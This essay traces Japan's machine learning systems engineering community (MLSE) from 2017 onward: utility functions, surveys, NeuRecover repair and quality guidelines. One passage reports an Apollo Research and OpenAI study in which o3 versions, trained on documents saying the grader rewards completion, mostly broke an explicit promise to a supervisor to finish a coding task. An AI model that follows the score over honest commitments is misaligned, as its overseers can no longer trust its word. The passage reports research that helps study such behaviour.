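He probably conceded too much. Maeda was right that statistical quality did not begin with deep learning, and this weakens the case for a discipline founded on its novelty. But postal readers had a narrow task and a daily supply of realistic tests, which a new medical or driving system lacks. Fukushima also mentioned the customer who asks the supplier to fix one specific error after another. Accepting an accuracy figure does not help with those requests, which need engineering methods whether or not the problem is old.

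Another participant, Mogi, proposed that data from a standard car could serve as a shared test for self-driving systems. Nakajima agreed that such a test might justify its cost for cars, but asked whether anyone could build an equally authoritative benchmark for every other application. Sato, from the data analysis company BrainPad, supported this doubt by pointing out that an image usually has a definite right answer, whereas a forecast's accuracy declines with time, and the correct answer may be unclear for a system that matches people with products.

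Nakajima preferred grades of assurance. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels, and the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 has four. He wanted a similar scale for machine learning, with the effort depending on how often a failure might happen and how much harm it would do, so a shopping recommendation would need much less evidence than a brake. He too wanted independent evaluators, but in a note sent after the workshop he warned that security evaluators varied greatly in skill and that weak ones did little more than check the paperwork.

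Grading makes Maruyama's proposal more practical, because 10,000 cases without a failure might be enough for a low grade but far too few for a high one. Maruyama liked the idea, and near the end of the discussion he said that Japanese-led research towards a world standard for judging quality would be the best candidate for a national project. Japanese groups have since published quality guidelines for machine learning systems.

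### The car that would not move

Before the workshop, Fukushima had collected comments from experts, one of whom held that nobody can write exact requirements for a machine learning system. Maruyama disagreed in the case of systems that optimise something, as in reinforcement learning. Such a system cannot learn unless the developer supplies a utility function, which gives outcomes a numerical score.

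His example came from his own company's demonstration of cars that learned not to collide. If the penalty for a collision is infinite, the car never moves, because any chance of a collision makes a trip infinitely bad. If a completed trip is worth 1 point and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with penalty P, the expected score is roughly 1 − P/1,000,000. Standing still scores 0, so driving is better only while P is below a million. Someone has to choose a finite penalty, and in doing so decides how many trips are worth one collision.

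Engineers who write a car's software by hand seldom have to state that the car should move, because they already know it. Maruyama said that implementers had always filled such gaps in the requirements with common sense. He also retold a story from a conference discussion in Melbourne that August, in which a robot is sent to fetch coffee from the Starbucks downstairs. The robot finds a long queue, shoots everyone in it and returns with the coffee. When asked why, it says that nobody had told it not to shoot people.

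Maeda asked whether one could define collision avoidance exactly. Maruyama called this a challenge and said that one probably could not write down the robot's whole utility function. He linked the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify which of countless facts matter to an action and which the action leaves unchanged. The rules define winning in a closed world such as the board game Go, but in an open world there is always something that nobody thought to mention, such as another queue.

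So he wanted stricter requirements but doubted that anyone could make them complete. Together, these views imply that engineers should restrict what an optimising system may do, because they cannot foresee all its behaviour. Sato similarly said that developers can define the requirements well enough if they use machine learning for a limited purpose.

The coffee story is dated in one respect, because a current language model has learned from its training text that shooting customers is wrong, and its developers no longer have to spell out every such rule. But the model may still not act accordingly. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores the model's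 work) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Neither version was a finished product, and the team created the conflict deliberately. But the late version had the instruction that the coffee robot lacked, and mostly followed the score instead. This supports Maruyama's concern about the utility function and suggests that adding more written requirements would not be enough.

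### Rules around a network

At the end of the workshop, Maruyama said that combining learned and rule-based parts was another subject worth funding. Rules could check the training data for errors or tidy up what a model produced. His favourite example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network guides an ordinary search through possible moves.

He took up a related problem himself the next year. "Guaranteeing Deep Neural Network Outputs in a Feasible Region" was one of two papers accepted for a workshop in Nara on 4 December 2018 (Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues, 2018, *Summary of iMLSE-18*). A feasible region is the set of outputs that the rules permit. The aim is a network whose outputs always stay in that region, no matter how strange the input or how poor the training.

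Engineers can do this in several ways, and the easiest to follow builds each output from the corners of the permitted region. Suppose a network controls two heaters whose combined power must not exceed 10 kilowatts. The permitted settings form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The network produces one raw output for each corner, and a fixed final step turns these into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The setting is the weighted average of the corners. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 5 kilowatts for one heater and 3 for the other. Every such set of weights gives a point in the triangle, so the limit holds regardless of the training data. Because each step is smooth, engineers can also train the network with the rule in place.

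The construction needs a bounded region that is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Many real rules define regions that are not convex. For example, a robot may pass a pillar on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes runs into the pillar. *Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (2025) presents another method with the same restriction and leaves non-convex regions to future work. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) moves the network's output onto the permitted set for rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Such rules can express the choice between left and right. *Casper* (2026) aims to guarantee that outputs made up of many separate choices follow the rules, with no problem-specific engineering beyond writing those rules down.

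With the heaters, the rule prevents an overload but not a cold room, because it always permits switching both off. It also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of and written into it, so the coffee robot would need a region that excludes shooting people.

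## The research group's work since 2018

Until the summer of 2018, the case for machine learning engineering rested mostly on a few people's experience of their own work. In June and July, MLSE surveyed a larger group online and received 278 valid responses. *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* (2019) ("Highly reliable machine learning systems"), an NII poster, reports that the organisers sent invitations to MLSE's own community, software engineering groups, and mailing lists for AI researchers and data scientists, and also invited people over social media.

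One question covered eight activities, such as collecting training data, testing, debugging and making decisions with customers. For each, respondents could answer that existing ways of thinking hardly worked any more, that the thinking still applied but the tools were immature, that specialised tools already existed, or that ordinary tools were enough. In their analysis, published in 2019, Ishikawa and Yoshioka found that making decisions with customers was the hardest activity. This fits the complaints about trials that never became products.

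The respondents also chose the qualities that had mattered in their projects so far and those they expected to matter in future ones.

| Quality | Past projects (%) | Future projects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output that people can accept or have explained to them | 71.0 | 64.7 |
| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Appealing, interesting or varied output | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3 | 43.9 |
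| Safety | 16.3 | 26.4 |
| Security | 11.4 | 23.0 |
| Privacy | 10.2 | 17.5 |

Maintenance rose by almost 17 points and security doubled. Perhaps many of these people had not yet kept a system running for long, and expected to worry about both once they did.

People who join a mailing list about machine learning or software engineering are probably more likely than others to think that combining the two poses special problems, so the survey cannot show how common these difficulties were among Japanese engineers in general. The change between the two columns is more reliable, since the same people answered both questions. About 60 per cent of respondents worked in research or software development, and only 2 per cent, or about six people, in quality assurance. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) point out another limit in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*: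 respondents chose from categories the researchers had drawn up beforehand. Such a survey can rank known difficulties but rarely reveals new ones.

In interviews in February 2019, two suppliers of machine learning systems and two companies that commission them said that they each judged their data and models in their own way and wanted a general standard. Handing a system over was also awkward, because nobody had settled what a machine learning project should leave for whoever maintains the system later. An ordinary project leaves design documents and test data in an agreed form.

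### Meetings at home and abroad

A similar movement, called Software Engineering for Machine Learning Applications (SEMLA), had started in Canada. Its founders, Giuliano Antoniol and Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, spoke at an MLSE seminar in Tokyo on 3 December 2018. In the seminar announcement, Antoniol lists the main challenges from SEMLA's first symposium, which include testing, accuracy and the rift between the machine learning and software engineering communities. Maruyama and his colleagues had apparently identified much the same problems.

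The next day Antoniol and Khomh were in Nara for the first International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering, which they had organised with Ishikawa and Yoshioka. The workshop received three submissions and accepted two. One was Maruyama's paper on keeping a network's outputs within permitted limits. The other, by Naoto Sato and colleagues, proposed a simpler way to evaluate how additional training affects a network. Takeo Imai gave a talk on what "equivalent" should mean when engineers check a deep learning compiler, a program that translates a network into a form that particular hardware can run. Jianjun Zhao of Kyushu University, whose group had already published at leading conferences on testing deep learning systems, gave the invited talk.

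Three submissions is very few for a subject that had drawn more than 500 people to MLSE's opening symposium that spring. At the end of 2018, the group had many people with problems to solve but few with results. Many in the Nara audience were new to the area, and Ishikawa and colleagues reported that there was no consensus even on how it differed from classical software engineering.

Leading members of MLSE surveyed the field in six articles for a special issue on machine learning engineering, which the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published in January 2019. Takahide Nogayama and Maruyama edited the issue. The first article sets out the aims of the discipline, and the others cover tools for development and operation, testing, security and privacy, human interfaces, and the management of projects and organisations.

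This differs quite a lot from Maruyama's list of December 2017. Neither reuse nor requirements has an article of its own, and security and human interfaces are new. The article on interfaces covers the people who prepare the data and train the model as well as those who use it. In their editorial, Nogayama and Maruyama also discuss having a person or another system take over whenever the model makes a mistake. They ask how anyone would detect the mistake and how the handover should work, which accuracy figures do not show.

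The group held an international symposium in 2019, and other meetings dealt with single topics. The connpass event page *Software Testing of Deep Learning System* (2019) describes an April seminar, held in English, on testing neural networks. The organisers wrote that demand for such techniques was high but few people used them yet. They had to add seats, and they took questions through MLSE's Slack channel.

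Members also meet at summer camps. For the camp of 30 June to 2 July 2022, Imai announced a scheme called Early Birds, meant to get more Japanese papers on machine learning into international conferences (digest of Slack posts, Kobayashi and Imai 2022). Authors could send in a draft in any state of completion, and reviewers would return advice without accepting or rejecting it. Anyone who preferred to speak got 15 minutes, followed by up to 30 minutes of discussion on how to get the work accepted. The first 13 mentors came from machine learning, software engineering, programming languages and computer systems. The scheme was a sensible response to the shortage of papers in Nara, though it is hard to know how many papers it produced.

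### Repairing a network without breaking it

Some members studied the problem that had started many of these discussions, which was that correcting a model in one place may make it worse in another. In a small example from the 2019 poster, adding artificially varied copies of the training pictures raised a model's overall accuracy from 78 to 82 per cent. But when the researchers measured accuracy separately for particular kinds of picture, such as those of red cars, they found more weak areas than before, and in different places.

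Ishikawa went on to lead Engineerable AI, a JST-funded project to give engineers finer control over such changes. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues tested one of its results, a method for repairing image classifiers, in *NeuRecover* (2022). Six of the seven authors worked at Fujitsu, and the seventh was Ishikawa. Susumu Tokumoto had been one of three industry speakers who described their problems at the Nara workshop.

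NeuRecover compares the finished network with a copy saved one round of training earlier. Among pictures set aside for the purpose, it finds those that only the earlier copy classified correctly and those that only the finished network did. For each weight it may change, it measures how far the weight moved between the two copies and how strongly it affects each group of pictures. It picks the weights that moved a lot and matter for the newly wrong pictures, and excludes any that matter for the newly right ones.

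The method then searches for better values for the chosen weights. It tries 200 sets of values at a time, for up to 100 rounds, and steers each set towards the best ones found so far. The score that guides the search rises as a set corrects more errors and keeps more correct answers intact.

The team tested NeuRecover on three network designs and three sets of pictures, one of traffic signs, one of everyday objects and animals, and one of clothing. They compared it with ordinary retraining and with an earlier repair method called Arachne. Retraining worked better when it didn't matter which errors were corrected. After ten rounds of initial training, retraining raised accuracy in all nine combinations of network and picture set, while NeuRecover lowered it in seven. However, NeuRecover turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones than retraining did in six of the nine.

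NeuRecover did much better when the team chose a specific error to repair, such as cats that the network took for dogs. In one of these tests, the network began with about 339 errors on the chosen label and 8,088 correct answers overall. NeuRecover corrected 4.6 per cent of those errors (about 16) and spoiled 0.5 per cent of the correct answers (about 40). Retraining corrected 17 per cent of the errors (about 59) but spoiled 4.9 per cent of the correct answers (about 400). Both methods also corrected other errors, so accuracy rose by 0.3 points with NeuRecover and 1.2 points with retraining.

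Retraining is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares only about the average. But if engineers have to investigate every new failure and explain it to a customer or a regulator, 40 failures are far more manageable than 400. The pattern held in all six tests of this kind. NeuRecover made between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the previously correct answers wrong, compared with between 2.3 and 12.7 per cent for retraining. Tokui and colleagues also presented the idea of targeted repair to practitioners from more than ten companies at an informal workshop, and all of them thought it was significant.

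The tradeoff is that NeuRecover corrected few of the chosen errors, never more than about an eighth. Some of the networks were also far from commercial quality, including one that classified only 58 per cent of its pictures correctly. The experiment shows that engineers can to some extent confine a change to part of a network, which is an advance on "changing anything changes everything", but they may still be unable to repair a given error that a customer reports.

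### Guidelines, and who wrote them

The companies interviewed in 2019 wanted a general standard for quality, and several Japanese organizations have since written one. MLSE members contributed to the best-known of these standards, but the group itself did not write them.

The QA4AI consortium, a separate association of companies and academics in which Ishikawa took part, published its first guideline in May 2019. It lists five things for developers to check: the data, the robustness of the model, the quality of the whole system, the agility of the development process, and the customer's expectations. Quality standards don't usually include customer expectations, but they matter here because a customer who expects every answer to be right will reject even a good system. The April 2024 edition has guidance on conversational systems built on language models.

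The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) issued the first edition of its Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline in 2020 and the fourth in 2023. AIST distinguishes external quality, or how well the learned component does its job, from internal quality, or what developers can examine and control while they build it. For a camera that detects pedestrians, external quality would include seldom missing a person, and internal quality would include having enough training pictures of people in the rain or at night. Developers set a level for external quality based on how much harm a failure could do, and that level determines how much work they do on internal quality. This is close to the graded assurance Nakajima recommended in 2017.

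Japan's industry ministry, together with the authorities for labour and fire safety, adapted AIST's approach for oil and chemical plants. In November 2020 they published a guide to assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety, followed by a second edition in March 2021. The guide works through specific uses, such as predicting how thin a pipe's wall has become. A narrow guide can cover what may go wrong, and the consequences of a mistake, in much more detail than a general one.

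MLSE's own contributions are more modest. Its working group on safety and security wrote a security guideline for machine learning systems. Ishikawa and Maruyama also edited a textbook, *機械学習工学* ("Machine learning engineering"), which Kodansha published in 2022. The textbook is significant given Maruyama's 2017 argument that a method had to exist before anyone could teach it.

### Bridges

Maruyama looked back on the group's work in a keynote to the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference on 7 December 2022. The Nara workshop had been part of the same conference series four years earlier. In the abstract, he said he would review what the group had and had not achieved.

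In his slides he described engineering as an agreement with society, with the safety factors of bridges as his example. A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect. If they expect 100 tonnes and apply a factor of three, they design the bridge to carry 300. Engineers can use physics to predict roughly when a beam will break, but not to determine how much spare strength is enough. People have to decide that by weighing the cost of more steel against the danger of a collapse. An engineer who then keeps to the agreed figure has done the job properly.

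Machine learning had no such figure. A hidden test might show that a system's error rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, but a hospital or a car maker cannot calculate whether that is good enough. Maruyama's point also helps explain why the guidelines matter, since they give suppliers and customers something to agree on even if their technical advice is imperfect.

The comparison has a weakness, though. Extra steel protects a bridge against many surprises, such as a heavier lorry, a poor weld or a stronger wind, but a learned system has no single quantity that developers can triple to get the same protection. More training pictures of rain will not necessarily help in snow. Society could agree on an acceptable error rate and still not know whether a given system would meet it in untested conditions.

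After five years, Maruyama thought that the group's biggest achievement was perhaps the community itself, and that machine learning engineering had yet to win public recognition as a discipline. This was a modest claim and probably a fair one. He spoke a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his claim was about the systems of that time.

### After language models

By July 2024 AIST had stated in *AI品質マネジメント講座 LLM合宿 参加者募集* (2024) that the methods in the fourth edition of its guideline could not be applied to generative models without changes. The document was a call for participants in a two-day camp that August to outline a new guideline for systems that use large language models. Nakajima gave the opening lecture. AIST published the first edition of a guideline for generative AI in 2025.

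The organisers of the camp limited it to systems built on another company's language model, because few companies could develop their own. In his 2017 account, Maruyama assumed that developers chose the training data, and much of what AIST called internal quality depends on knowing what those data contain. A company using another company's model usually cannot inspect the data, and it cannot use NeuRecover, which needs the network's weights and an earlier copy of them. It can still write requirements, test the answers, and put ordinary code around the model to catch some mistakes, which is closer to how software engineers have always handled components bought from someone else.

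Within MLSE, Maruyama responded by proposing a working group on optimisation. In his application of October 2024, he planned to consult specialists in fields that deal with unforeseen change, including law, ecology and control theory. He and his colleagues began work that December, and by the time he drew up a session for the 2025 summer camp, they had interviewed experts in mathematical optimisation, the search for new materials and control engineering. They intended to finish with a paper or book that could serve as a reference for the new field.

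This is quite different from helping companies test image classifiers, and it makes the group's subject broader and less definite than it was in 2018. Under MLSE's rules, the working group for such a project must have a goal it can plausibly reach within three years. It gets no money in the financial year in which it starts, and the steering committee decides at each summer camp whether it should continue. The three-year limit means the optimisation project should have its results by about the end of 2027. JSSST lists Imai, now at the company Idein, as MLSE's chair.
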